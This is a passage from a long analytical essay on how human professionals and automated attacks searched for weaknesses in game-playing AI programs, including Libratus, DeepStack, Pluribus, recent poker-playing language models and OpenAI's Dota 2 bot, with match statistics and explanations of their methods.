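The professionals did not know the rule. *Artificial Intelligence Is About to Conquer Poker, But Not Without Human Help* (2017) describes Kim as tired and frustrated, and Sandholm as unwilling to reveal how the program worked. *The poker-playing AI is getting smarter and the humans are getting tired* reports that, at the start of the third week, the players believed the developers were adjusting Libratus by hand at night.

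The suspicion was reasonable, because Les and Kim had played in 2015, when the developers removed Claudico's largest bets partway through the match. This time, Les said that the team had attacked specific weaknesses "relentlessly", but that these slowly disappeared after a few days. Chou said that a weakness they found would be gone the next day. The published rule could produce both patterns, since Libratus could repair its response to a single heavily used bet size overnight but would need longer if the team had found several.

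The developers responded to the speculation after the match. Sandholm described the three nightly patches as an automatic process, and *AI has definitively bested humans at poker* treated his account as settling the matter. eTeknix's *AI Wipes the Floor with Four Poker Pros* reports that the team denied changing the program overnight and said Libratus had reacted during play to flaws in the humans' game. That explanation is wrong, because Sandholm had said that the program repaired its own flaws at night.

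The computing figures fit the developers' account. Brown and Sandholm report that the self-improver used about 3 million core hours (one core hour is one processor core working for an hour) on 196 machines with 28 cores each. If the total counts every core, it equals about 23 days of continuous work, close to the length of the match. These figures don't rule out changes made by hand as well, but the automatic repairs are enough to explain what Les and Chou described.

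### What the match can show when both sides changed

Libratus, with nightly repairs, beat these four players over 20 days. The result does not show how the version from the first morning would have done without those repairs, because by the end both the program and the humans' play had changed.

Communications of the ACM credits the background repairs with foiling players whose basic plan was to find weaknesses. The scores are consistent with that explanation, since Libratus won 14 mbb/game in the first six days and 204 in the remaining 14. But the repairs mattered only in hands where a human made an unusual first-round bet. If that happened in half of all hands, the repairs would have had to add 380 mbb to Libratus's winnings in each of them to account for the whole difference, far more than expected if the rounding errors were as small as the developers believed. Luck, tiredness and the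 failed reraising plan probably account for much of the change.

Sandholm told Eadicicco that Libratus needed the new algorithms in all three of its components to win. The games against Baby Tartanian8 support his claim for the live calculation, which turned a roughly even contest into a clear win. The developers have published no comparable test of the self-improver.

They could have tested it during the match by having one duplicate pair of humans play a frozen copy of Libratus while the other pair played the version that improved. Each pair would have played 60,000 hands. Given the standard deviation of about 14 big blinds estimated from the match, the comparison could have detected only differences of at least about 160 mbb/game, which is more than Libratus's winning margin.

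## DeepStack, 2016: players working alone and a program that tests many bet sizes

The University of Alberta group behind Polaris and Cepheus, working with researchers in Prague, tested a no-limit program called DeepStack in late 2016, a few weeks before the Libratus match. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that the International Federation of Poker helped them recruit 33 players from 17 countries through its member organisations. The researchers accepted only players who described themselves as professionals when they registered. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, with the same blinds and starting chips as in the Claudico and Libratus matches.

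Only 11 players finished, one of them after the deadline. Together, the 33 played 44,852 hands and lost 492 mbb/game in chips. Measured with AIVAT, which removes much of the luck, the loss was 486 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 40. DeepStack beat ten of the 11 finishers by a statistically significant margin. It also led the eleventh, Martin Sturc, by an estimated 70 mbb/game, but that was within the margin of error.

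The overall figure overstates how well DeepStack did against committed opponents. The 11 finishers lost an average of 394 mbb/game, while the 22 who dropped out lost about 742, nearly as much as if they had folded every hand. Losing players had little reason to continue. At the average speed of play, 3,000 hands took about 37 hours at one table, though players could use up to four tables at once. The organisers paid only the three finishers with the best AIVAT results, who received CA$5,000, CA$2,500 and CA$1,250.

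Phil Laak, who had played Polaris in 2007, was the median finisher and lost 212 mbb/game to DeepStack. The best four players lost an average of 126 mbb/game, close to the 147 that Libratus won from its four specialists. But picking the best four after seeing the results makes them look stronger than they were, so the comparison cannot show which program was better.

### What one player could learn in 3,000 hands

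The players saw DeepStack's cards only when a hand went to a showdown. Brown estimated that this happens in about a third of hands in ordinary play. At that rate, a player who finished the match would have seen DeepStack's cards in around 1,000 hands. The team that played Libratus could study 6,000 hands after one day. A situation that arises once in 200 hands would have come up about 15 times in a whole DeepStack match, but a player would need 96 observations to detect a ten-point difference in a frequency.

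Pooling results could have helped, but each player had a separate online match, and in their account of the matches the researchers mention neither a ban on comparing notes nor a way to do so. The prizes also discouraged sharing, because a leader who taught the runner-up a useful trick could drop to second place and lose CA$2,500. In the Libratus match, by contrast, a discovery that all four players shared and used left every prize unchanged.

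Players could tell almost nothing from their own results about whether an experiment had worked. The table shows DeepStack's winnings against five of the players who finished, in mbb/game, with margins of error.

| Player | In chips | Adjusted for luck |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | +70 ± 119 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −65 ± 648 | +126 ± 103 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | +411 ± 138 |
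| Phil Laak | +774 ± 677 | +212 ± 143 |
| Muskan Sethi | +2,144 ± 1,019 | +1,009 ± 184 |

Sturc finished more than 1,500 big blinds ahead and could easily have believed he had found a weakness. Lesnoy finished slightly ahead in chips, although he lost heavily by the adjusted estimate.

The players had one advantage over the team that played against Libratus. DeepStack did not adapt to its opponents or repair itself overnight, so any real weakness would have lasted the whole four weeks. The players were unlikely to find one in its timing. In the first round, DeepStack usually replied almost at once because it saved its calculation for each betting sequence and reused it. As with Libratus, a longer pause should have revealed little about its cards.

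### Answering the exact bet in every round

Libratus used nested subgame solving to compute responses to exact bet sizes, but only from the third round on. DeepStack did something similar in every round, using a method called continual re-solving. It stored no strategy for the whole game. Each time it had to act, it computed a strategy for the next part of the hand, used it to choose one action and then discarded it.

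Between actions, DeepStack kept a record of how likely it was to hold each possible pair of cards, given how it had played so far. If two pairs were equally likely, and its strategy was to bet 80% of the time with one and 20% with the other, then after a bet the first pair would be four times as likely as the second.

For each hand the opponent might hold, DeepStack also kept a limit on how much that hand should be able to earn. Its next strategy had to keep every hand within its limit, as in the augmented subgame that Libratus solved. DeepStack updated these limits after its own actions and after new cards, but it did not need to change them when the opponent bet. If the opponent bet 73 chips into a pot of 100, DeepStack began its next calculation with 173 chips in the pot and 73 to call. Claudico would have treated the same bet as one of the sizes on its list.

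Calculating to the end of every hand would have taken too long, so in the first two rounds DeepStack looked ahead only to the end of the current round and used neural networks to estimate what each hand would be worth from there. The researchers trained the two main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations. DeepStack also considered only a few sizes for future bets, usually half the pot, the whole pot and all-in, so each calculation took less than five seconds on one graphics card.

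Moravčík and colleagues proved that the exploitability of continual re-solving is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is a limit on the error in the networks' estimates, T is the number of passes the solving algorithm makes, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better networks and longer calculations can therefore bring the strategy as close to equilibrium as desired. The proof assumes that the calculation includes every legal bet, however, so it does not cover the version that played the professionals. That version always knew the true size of the pot, but its estimates could still be wrong when an opponent used a bet size that it had left out.

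### An attack that knows the program's probabilities

The researchers looked for such weaknesses with an automated attack called local best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016) designed it in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* for programs whose exact exploitability nobody can compute. The attack uses the program's probability of taking each action with each possible hand, information that no human opponent had.

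At the start of a hand, the attacker treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities in the same way that DeepStack tracked its own cards. It then compares a set of possible actions, assuming that after the program's immediate response both sides will only check or call until the end of the hand. If there is no bet to call, a bet of a into a pot of P is worth

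fP + (1 − f)[w(P + a) − (1 − w)a],

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that call.

Suppose the pot holds 1,000 chips and the attacker has a 20% chance of winning if both sides check. The folding rates and winning chances in the table are invented for illustration.

| Action | Program folds | Attacker wins if called | Value in chips |
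|---|---|---|---|
| Check | – | – | 200 |
| Bet 500 | 50% | 12% | 370 |
| Bet 1,000 | 60% | 10% | 320 |

The attacker bets 500. A human who noticed that the program folded too often might choose the same bet, but would need many hands to estimate the percentages that the attacker can look up.

Lisý and Bowling tried the attack on programs from the annual computer poker competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which had finished second and third in 2016. They also built Full Cards, a program that did not group hands but whose strategy was computed with only pot-sized and all-in bets. To make that computation feasible, they gave each player half the usual number of chips. Moravčík and colleagues later ran the attack on DeepStack. The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb/game. In the tests that allowed the attacker to bet, it checked or called through the first two rounds and bet only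 in the last two.

| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

Each of the three competition programs lost more than four times the 750 mbb/game it would have lost by folding every hand. An attacker that only called or folded, and never bet, still won at least 407 mbb/game from each program.

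The 56 bet sizes ran from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in. Giving the attacker all of them did not always help. Hyperborean, an Alberta program, lost 4,789 mbb/game when the attacker used only sizes included in Hyperborean's own model of the game, slightly more than it lost to the full set. Rounding cannot explain that loss, because none of those bets needed rounding. Lisý and Bowling attribute it to the way the program grouped hands together. Human players would struggle to find this kind of error, because working out which hands the program treats as the same is much harder than trying an odd bet size.

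The Full Cards results show how much a program can lose through rounding alone. The attacker lost when it used only the bet sizes Full Cards had been trained on, but won 2,403 mbb/game with the larger set. Rounding at random instead of by a fixed rule reduced the weakness, as it had for Claudico, but the attacker still won 1,981 mbb/game.

The attacker could also do worse when it had more freedom. It won 3,763 mbb/game from Slumbot when it had to wait until the third round to bet, but only 763 when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the start. Lisý and Bowling explain that the attacker made large bets before it had learned much about Slumbot's cards, or drove Slumbot to fold before the pot had grown.

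The fault is easy to see against a program that always calls. The best plan against such a program is to wait for all five shared cards, then go all-in whenever the chance of winning is above 50%. With 200 big blinds each, that earns about 50 big blinds per hand. An attacker allowed to go all-in from the first round won only 34 per hand, because it did so as soon as it was a slight favourite. When it had to wait for the third round, it won 49.

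### Why DeepStack's result proves little

The attack lost to DeepStack in every setting. One version used its 56 bet sizes only in the second round, where DeepStack relied most on its neural networks, and lost 602 mbb/game. DeepStack did not have the large weaknesses that this attack had found in the competition programs, but it may have had others.

Local best response plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more than the true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the tested program's exploitability. A program that beats it may still lose to a better opponent.

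Lisý and Bowling measured how far the attack can fall short of a true best response. When both sides could use only pot-sized and all-in bets, the attacker lost 536 mbb/game to Full Cards, while a true best response limited to the same bets won 90, a difference of 626 mbb/game. If the attack fell equally short against DeepStack in the setting where it lost 383, a perfect opponent would win about 243 mbb/game, more than Libratus won from its professionals. Nobody knows the real figure, because Full Cards is a different program playing with fewer chips.

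The professionals who played DeepStack could plan several bets ahead but had to guess its probabilities from a few thousand hands. The attacking program knew the probabilities but could not plan ahead. Neither the human matches nor the program's test therefore shows how DeepStack would do against an opponent with both abilities, such as a program trained specifically to beat it. Researchers later found serious weaknesses in Go programs by training opponents this way.

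### Poker programs and language models in 2026

Recent papers mostly report how programs do against each other, not how exploitable they are. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) describe a program that their company, GTO Wizard, sells to poker players as a training tool. It beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. Local best response had beaten the 2016 version of Slumbot by about 20 times as much. Like Cepheus against Polaris, GTO Wizard's program plays close to equilibrium and wins only a small part of what it could by exploiting its opponents' weaknesses.

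The same limitation applies to the company's tests of language models, each of which played 5,000 hands. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 160 mbb/game after adjustment for luck, compared with 1,362 for the much older GPT-4. Provost and colleagues call the models "likely highly exploitable" because they seldom randomise and do not seem to account for the full range of hands they or their opponents could hold. The researchers did not measure exploitability, but a human could use the patterns they found. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, for example, it reraised only with its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. An opponent who noticed this could safely fold most hands to a reraise.

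GPT-5.3 also misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing suited with unsuited cards. These mistakes cost it money, but a human would find them hard to target because the betting does not reveal when they happen.

A model that does better against GTO Wizard's program isn't necessarily harder to exploit. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave language models rules written by expert players. For each decision, the system classified the hand and the situation, looked up the relevant advice and gave the model a short list of reasonable actions. GPT-5.5's loss fell from 132 mbb/game to 57, with a standard error of 21. But the researchers published the rules, so an opponent could study how many bets the system would make or call with each type of hand. The model also started a new conversation for each hand, so it would not remember a trick that had worked against it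 in an earlier one.

Researchers still seldom report exploitability for dedicated poker programs. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a hold'em program by self-play for four days without giving it a fixed list of bet sizes. It learned which sizes to use, and training exposed it to a wide variety of them. Over 900,000 hands it finished 13.5 mbb/game ahead of Slumbot, with a margin of error of 36.7, so the two were about equal.

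Kubíček and colleagues also give a local best response value of −1,622.7, with a margin of 158.9. If the minus sign means the attacker lost, as it does in the DeepStack results, the test revealed no weakness. If it means the program lost, it lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. The program's break-even result against Slumbot is compatible with either reading.

### AlphaExploitem

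DeepStack treated every hand as if it were the first against a new opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a program from Delft University of Technology that uses earlier hands to look for weaknesses in its opponent's play. One neural network summarises each completed hand, and another combines the summaries into a description of the opponent. The program bases its play on this description, its own cards and the current betting.

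It learned by playing strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of older versions, and weak opponents the researchers had designed by hand, including one that almost always raised, one that nearly always folded and one that always called. The researchers then tested it against these players and others it had not met in training. To see how much it gained from remembering earlier hands, they also tested it with that information hidden. They used Leduc hold'em and Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with a three-card deck and one private card per player. The table gives its winnings in big blinds per hand.

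| Game and opponents | With earlier hands | Without earlier hands |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, seen in training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc, the program won twice as much with memory as without it, and it did as well against new opponents as against familiar ones. It came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, but that does not show that it is safe from exploitation, because an equilibrium strategy does not adapt to attack a weakness.

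Probing would cost a human more against a program like this, because the program might detect the unusual play and exploit it. The human could also set a trap like the one in Li and Huang's tests, perhaps by folding too often in small pots until the program began to bluff more, and then calling.

Murgoci and colleagues did not test AlphaExploitem against this kind of deception. One of their Kuhn poker opponents switched between two styles every 50 hands, but none of the hand-made players adapted to the program's play. They also say that the program eventually loses information about old hands, and that a suitable set of weak opponents may be harder to design for full Texas hold'em.

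## Pluribus, 2019: a fixed strategy at a six-player table

After Libratus, Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, the most common form of poker. The 15 professionals who played it included Kim, Les, Chou and McAulay, the four who had lost to Libratus. Pluribus did not repair itself overnight or adapt to its opponents, so any weakness a player found on the first day would remain until the end.

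### Why more players make a strategy harder to defend

A three-player coin game shows how an equilibrium strategy can lose. Each player secretly picks heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1, and if all three match, nobody pays. When everyone picks at random with equal chances, the players are in equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two players agree in advance to follow the same secret, random list of heads and tails, the third player, still picking at random, differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. No other strategy would help the third player, because the list is secret.

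Poker players could work together in a similar way by telling each other their cards. Five humans who did so would each know ten private cards instead of two. They could also raise and reraise each other to make Pluribus pay more to stay in a hand.

The self-play method behind Pluribus also guarantees less with six players than with two. In a two-player game, the average strategy it produces approaches an equilibrium. With more players, the method ensures only that the program does about as well in training as the best fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. Those opponents were copies of Pluribus, and humans play differently. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it had not been clear that the two-player techniques would be enough to reach the highest professional level.

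Extra players at the table give a program some protection, because they make attacking it more expensive. If each opponent continues against a reraise with 10% of hands, a bluff succeeds 90% of the time against one opponent but only 59% against five. A human who reraised with nearly every hand, as the team did against Libratus on day seven, would also lose chips to the other humans.

### The two experiments

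In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played five humans at a time. The humans came from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million at poker, and they played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Everyone started each hand with 10,000 chips, half as many as in the Libratus match, and the big blind was 100 chips.

In the second, one human played five copies of Pluribus for 5,000 hands. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson did this first. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player cash-game player in the world, finished after Brown and Sandholm submitted their paper, so his result appears only in the developers' announcement (Facebook AI, 2019).

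The table gives Pluribus's lead in big blinds per 100 hands, after AIVAT removed much of the effect of luck. The ranges, Loeliger's p value, and the standard error and p value for the three players combined are calculated from the published figures.

| Opponents | Lead | Standard error | One-sided p value | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans at a time | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.028 | −0.1 to 9.7 |
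| Elias | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.033 | −0.3 to 8.3 |
| Ferguson | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.11 | −1.4 to 6.4 |
| Loeliger | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.31 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| The three together | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.013 | 0.3 to 4.4 |

Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test for whether Pluribus was winning. By that test, its leads over the five-human tables and over Elias are statistically significant, but its leads over Ferguson and Loeliger are not. By the stricter two-sided test, only the combined result against the three individual players is significant. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on a poker-playing language model, says that one top professional finished roughly even with Pluribus. This presumably means Loeliger, who may have been slightly better or slightly worse than the program.

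Facebook AI's announcement gives a p value of 0.021 for the first experiment, while the paper gives 0.028. The announcement probably includes 13 hands that the humans played beyond the planned number, which the paper excludes. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that including these hands would raise the lead from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game. That lead would give a p value of 0.021. To raise it that much, Pluribus must have won about 33 big blinds in the 13 hands, after the correction for luck.

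In the second experiment, the researchers reduced luck further by replaying each hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracting its result from the human's. On average, that copy breaks even against the other five.

The two experiments also test different risks. Five copies of Pluribus play compatible parts of one strategy, like sellers who have already spaced themselves evenly in the Lemonade Stand Game, and the human's strategy has to fit with theirs. When Pluribus plays against five humans, its fixed strategy has to fit with whatever they play.

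### What the players knew

In the first experiment, the humans knew which seat was Pluribus. They saw each other under aliases that stayed the same throughout, so they could track each opponent's habits without knowing who it was. The researchers asked the players not to find out each other's identities, collude, or mention the experiment to anyone while it was running. They also barred players from using software to help form a strategy during play.

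These rules prevented the nightly team reviews that the professionals held during the Libratus match. Brown and Sandholm also don't mention giving the players a daily log of hidden cards like the one they gave the Libratus players. Each human had to work from memory and from whatever cards Pluribus showed at the end of a hand, usually while playing four tables at once and later up to six.

The pay gave the human players little reason to concentrate on Pluribus. They earned an average of $1 per hand. Each player's rate rose or fell by half a cent for every mbb/game won or lost after luck correction, within limits of $0.40 and $1.60. A chip won from another human counted as much as one won from the program. The total was fixed at $50,000, so if all the humans had learned to beat Pluribus equally well, none of them would have earned more.

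Elias and Ferguson played at home on their own schedules. Neither knew who the other was or how he was doing. The researchers told them that Pluribus would not change its strategy based on how long they took to act. Each received $2,000, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that Ferguson earned another $2,000 for doing better than Elias.

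They had a better chance to study Pluribus than the players in the first experiment, because all five opponents followed the same strategy. Elias had also practiced against it while it was still improving. Quartz quotes him as saying he played thousands of hands a day against five copies, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that he alerted the researchers when the program made a mistake. This presumably happened before the 5,000 measured hands. If so, some of the weaknesses he knew about were probably gone by then.

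### Preparing for opponents who change strategy

Libratus calculated to the end of the hand from the third betting round onward. With six players, there are too many possible continuations for a program to do this early in a hand, so Pluribus calculated only part of the way ahead and estimated the value of each situation it reached.

Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show how this can go wrong. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will then choose rock, paper or scissors at random. Every move appears to be worth zero, so the program may always play rock. The opponent can switch to paper and win every time.

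To avoid this, Pluribus let every player in its calculation choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One was its blueprint, and the others were versions of it changed to fold, call or raise more often. To make the calling version, for example, the researchers multiplied the probability of calling by five at every decision and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%.

For example, if the blueprint calls a pot-sized bet 50% of the time in the one-bet river game, the folding version calls 17% of the time and the calling version 83%. The table gives the bettor's average winnings, in pots, for three bluffing strategies, each of which also bets every winning hand.

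| Bettor's strategy | Caller follows the blueprint | Caller folds more | Caller calls more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff with every losing hand | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Never bluff | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Bluff with half the losing hands | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

All three strategies have the same calculated value if the caller always follows the blueprint. If the caller can switch strategies, the first two are worth only 0.58, so the program chooses the balanced one.

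Pluribus itself could also choose among the four strategies. In an earlier two-player program by the same researchers, only the opponent could switch strategies, which made the program too cautious.

These four strategies cover only broad changes in style. A human could make a narrower change, such as calling more often only when a flush was possible, and Pluribus's calculation might not account for it. This matters mainly in the first two betting rounds, because from the third onwards Pluribus calculated to the end of the hand.

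Pluribus also relied on unsafe subgame solving, which Libratus used only for its first live calculation in each hand. This method assumed that opponents had played the earlier rounds as Pluribus would have, so its estimate of their cards could be wrong. To reduce this risk, Pluribus started each calculation from the beginning of the current betting round, which allowed for unusual play within that round. But if a human had called with an unusual hand in the first round, Pluribus could still start the second with a wrong estimate of that player's cards.

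### A plan for every possible hand

Like DeepStack, Pluribus tracked how likely it was to hold each possible pair of cards, given how it had played so far. Before acting, it calculated what it would do with each of the 1,326 pairs, then followed the plan for the pair it held.

Pluribus planned for all its possible hands together, so it could balance bets with strong hands against enough bluffs to make folding costly. It chose its actions at random, in the proportions the plan required. Elias considered this its main strength and the thing most people find hardest to do. Ferguson found it "really hard to pin him down on any kind of hand".

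Pluribus had visible habits. It often opened a betting round with a bet after only calling in the round before. Players call this a donk bet and usually regard it as a mistake. Michael Gagliano, one of the 13 professionals, also noticed bet sizes that humans didn't use. Unlike Claudico, Pluribus had learned in training not to limp, except from the small blind. A human could easily recognise the donk bets, but would profit from them only by finding an imbalance in the hands behind them. None of the players the developers quote describes such an imbalance.

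### The bet sizes that Pluribus still rounded

From the second round onwards, Pluribus added any unfamiliar bet to its model and recalculated. In the first round, it did this only if the raise was more than 100 chips from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remained in the hand. Otherwise, it rounded the raise at random to a nearby size, using Claudico's rule.

Suppose the blueprint contained raises to 250 and 450 chips, and a human opened with a raise to 350. Pluribus would treat it as a raise to 250 or 450. Ignoring later betting, a player with no chips in the pot would need to win 41% of the time to justify calling the real raise, compared with 38% for a raise to 250 and 43% for a raise to 450, so the error is small. The blueprint's real gaps may have been narrower, because it allowed up to 14 raise sizes in some situations and was particularly detailed in the first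 round.

The limit on the number of players left a potentially larger gap. When the first player to act raises, all six players are still in the hand, so if Pluribus is next, it has to round the raise to a size in the blueprint, however far apart the two sizes are. A human acting first could therefore have tested very unusual raises. But the four other humans could also respond to such a raise, so the player might lose more to them than they gained from Pluribus.

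Claudico's rounding errors carried over into later rounds. Pluribus calculated afresh in the second round, which should have prevented much of this, but its estimate of the opponents' cards still depended on the rounded raise.

### Did the humans have ample time?

Facebook AI claims that thousands of hands over several days gave the experts "ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt", but the number of hands each expert played makes this doubtful. In the first experiment, the median professional played 2,560 hands, or about 14 hours at the usual pace of 180 hands per hour, and the busiest played 9,121. By comparison, each of Libratus's opponents played 30,000 hands and could study the team's complete log.

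Pluribus also folded about three quarters of its hands in the first round, based on figures in Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Rational AI*. The median player therefore saw it stay in a hand roughly 670 times, across six seats that each require different play. A situation that arises once in 200 hands would have come up about 13 times for that player and 46 times for the busiest one, well short of the 96 observations needed to detect a ten-percentage-point difference in a frequency.

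The players could learn little from their own results. None of the 13 had a result distinguishable from zero, even after a modest correction for luck that they did not see until the experiment was over. The results also included chips won from and lost to other humans, so a player who was ahead might still have been losing to Pluribus.

Brown and Sandholm note that Pluribus won at a fairly steady rate over the 12 days, and they take this as a sign that the humans had not found a weakness. But the experiment was too short to detect most changes. The standard error of the win rate is about 35 mbb/game for each half of the match and about 50 for the difference between the halves. If Pluribus had won 95 mbb/game in the first half and broken even in the second, the change would not quite have been statistically significant.

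The humans did have enough time to find a large weakness that they could trigger whenever they wanted. Schnizlein and colleagues' method needed only 100 hands to locate a program's rounding borders, and Claudico's opponents had found bad bet sizes by experiment. The results are therefore better evidence against such a weakness than against smaller errors in how often Pluribus chose each action. They provide almost no evidence about collusion, which the researchers had asked the players to avoid. Facebook AI acknowledges that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate and collude, and that self-play can fail in games that depend on coordination.

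### Later analyses of the hands

Brown and Sandholm published the hands from the first experiment. The sample in *Standalone parser for the hands that pluribus played*, a free program for reading the files, includes all six players' private cards, even when they folded, so anyone can study information that the professionals did not have.

Paterson and Sanders (2025), in *Playing the Player*, point out that Pluribus lost chips in these hands and comes out ahead only after the luck correction. They built a rival program to exploit human mistakes, and consider 10,000 hands too few to judge a player.

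Pluribus did lose chips, but that doesn't contradict the corrected result. Brown and Sandholm say that AIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of about nine, so the standard error without it would have been about 75 mbb/game. With an error that large, a player with a true edge of 48 mbb/game would still lose chips about one time in four. With the correction, 10,000 hands are as informative as about 90,000 uncorrected ones, more than the 50,000 that Paterson and Sanders set as a minimum. They also misdescribe AIVAT as a score for how closely Pluribus followed its own estimate of perfect play.

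Haaf and colleagues examined whether a win or a loss affected how Pluribus played the next hand, a pattern more typical of human players. They found that it folded more often after both, by eight percentage points after a loss. If Pluribus had really reacted this way, a human could have profited by raising more often just after it lost a pot.

This is hard to reconcile with a strategy that ignored earlier hands. But the humans might have raised more after a large pot, for example, and Pluribus would then have folded more without changing its strategy. Haaf and colleagues tried to allow for the quality of each decision, but their model predicted the winner of a hand correctly only 58% of the time, and they acknowledge that this could undermine their conclusions. They also mistook the hands for Pluribus's training data.

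Outside researchers can search the 10,000 hands for weaknesses, but they cannot test a suspected weakness by playing against Pluribus. The developers withheld the code because they feared that it would damage online poker.

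## Dota 2 and StarCraft II, 2017 to 2019: unusual tactics against agents trained by self-play

In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they must infer the opponent's plans from glimpses. A human looking for weaknesses in a program can buy unusual items, attack at odd times, take unexpected routes or move units in ways players normally wouldn't.

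Libratus and DeepStack could calculate a new response to an unfamiliar bet, but the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs, usually called agents, did not search ahead during play. A neural network took in what the agent had observed so far and produced probabilities for its next action. If a human created a situation unlike anything in training, the agent had only that network to rely on.

### The one-against-one Dota 2 bot

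In a normal game of Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Waves of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march towards the enemy base along paths defended by towers. OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played a one-against-one version, in which a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. The bot learned by self-play, without studying human games.

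OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results against professionals and former professionals during the week of The International, the game's biggest tournament.

| Date | Opponent | Bot's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi | 2–0 |

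Sumail, the top one-on-one player, called the bot unbeatable, and OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) describes it as undefeated against him. However, OpenAI's wording suggests that he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand stores charges when a nearby enemy uses abilities, and its owner can spend them to heal. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand because OpenAI had restricted the bots in training to a few dozen sets of purchases that did not include this one. The developers added it and continued training. This closed a gap that a human had used, as Libratus's overnight repairs did, but here people chose what to repair.

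The public soon found more weaknesses when OpenAI set up the bot at the tournament and let visitors try to beat it by any means. The visitors played more than 1,000 games, and OpenAI sorted their successful methods into three types.

One method was to draw the bot's creeps out of position. A player repeatedly caught their attention just as they appeared, until dozens of them were chasing the player around the map. Without their help, the bot eventually lost its tower. Another method was to buy two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made the player much faster than the bot at the start. The player could use this speed to kill the bot once, then had to turn the lead into a second kill. The last method was to hit the bot with three to five damaging spells, called razes, in quick succession. This took great skill, and the players who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000,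 while 58% of players were below 3,000.

The first two methods depended more on knowing what to do than on unusual skill. The professionals probably missed them because they played only 27 games in the table, mostly trying to win in a normal way. If a working trick appeared in one game in 100, there would be a 76% chance of seeing none in 27 games, but 1,000 games would include about ten.

A player could also confirm such a trick much faster than they could work out how often a poker bot bluffs. A player who normally loses to the bot 99 times in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning the next two games. If both wins follow the same odd purchase, the player has good reason to try it again.

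Strange behaviour did not always work. Another player tried and failed to distract the bot by rushing at it with a courier, a unit that normally carries items.

### Why self-play leaves situations untrained

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so a situation comes up only if one of the copies creates it. Agents drop tactics that lose, and their copies then stop practising against those tactics. This is a problem when a tactic loses only because the agent hasn't yet learned to use it well.

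In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Building aircraft without knowing how to use them makes it play worse, so training discourages aircraft long before the agent discovers what they are good for. A human who already knows how to use aircraft can then attack an agent that has had little practice against them.

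Random experiments seldom fill such gaps. OpenAI (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, its later agent for the five-player game, trained on about 45,000 years of Dota 2, or roughly 500 million games of 45 minutes. A tactic that needed three independent choices, each of which the agent makes only 1% of the time, would come up in about 500 of those games. A tactic that needed five such choices would have only about a 5% chance of coming up even once.

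Drawing creeps away is probably hard for a bot to discover by exploring at random. Attracting one wave achieves little, so the bot would have to keep doing it for several waves before it saw the benefit. A human who knows the rules can plan the tactic in advance.

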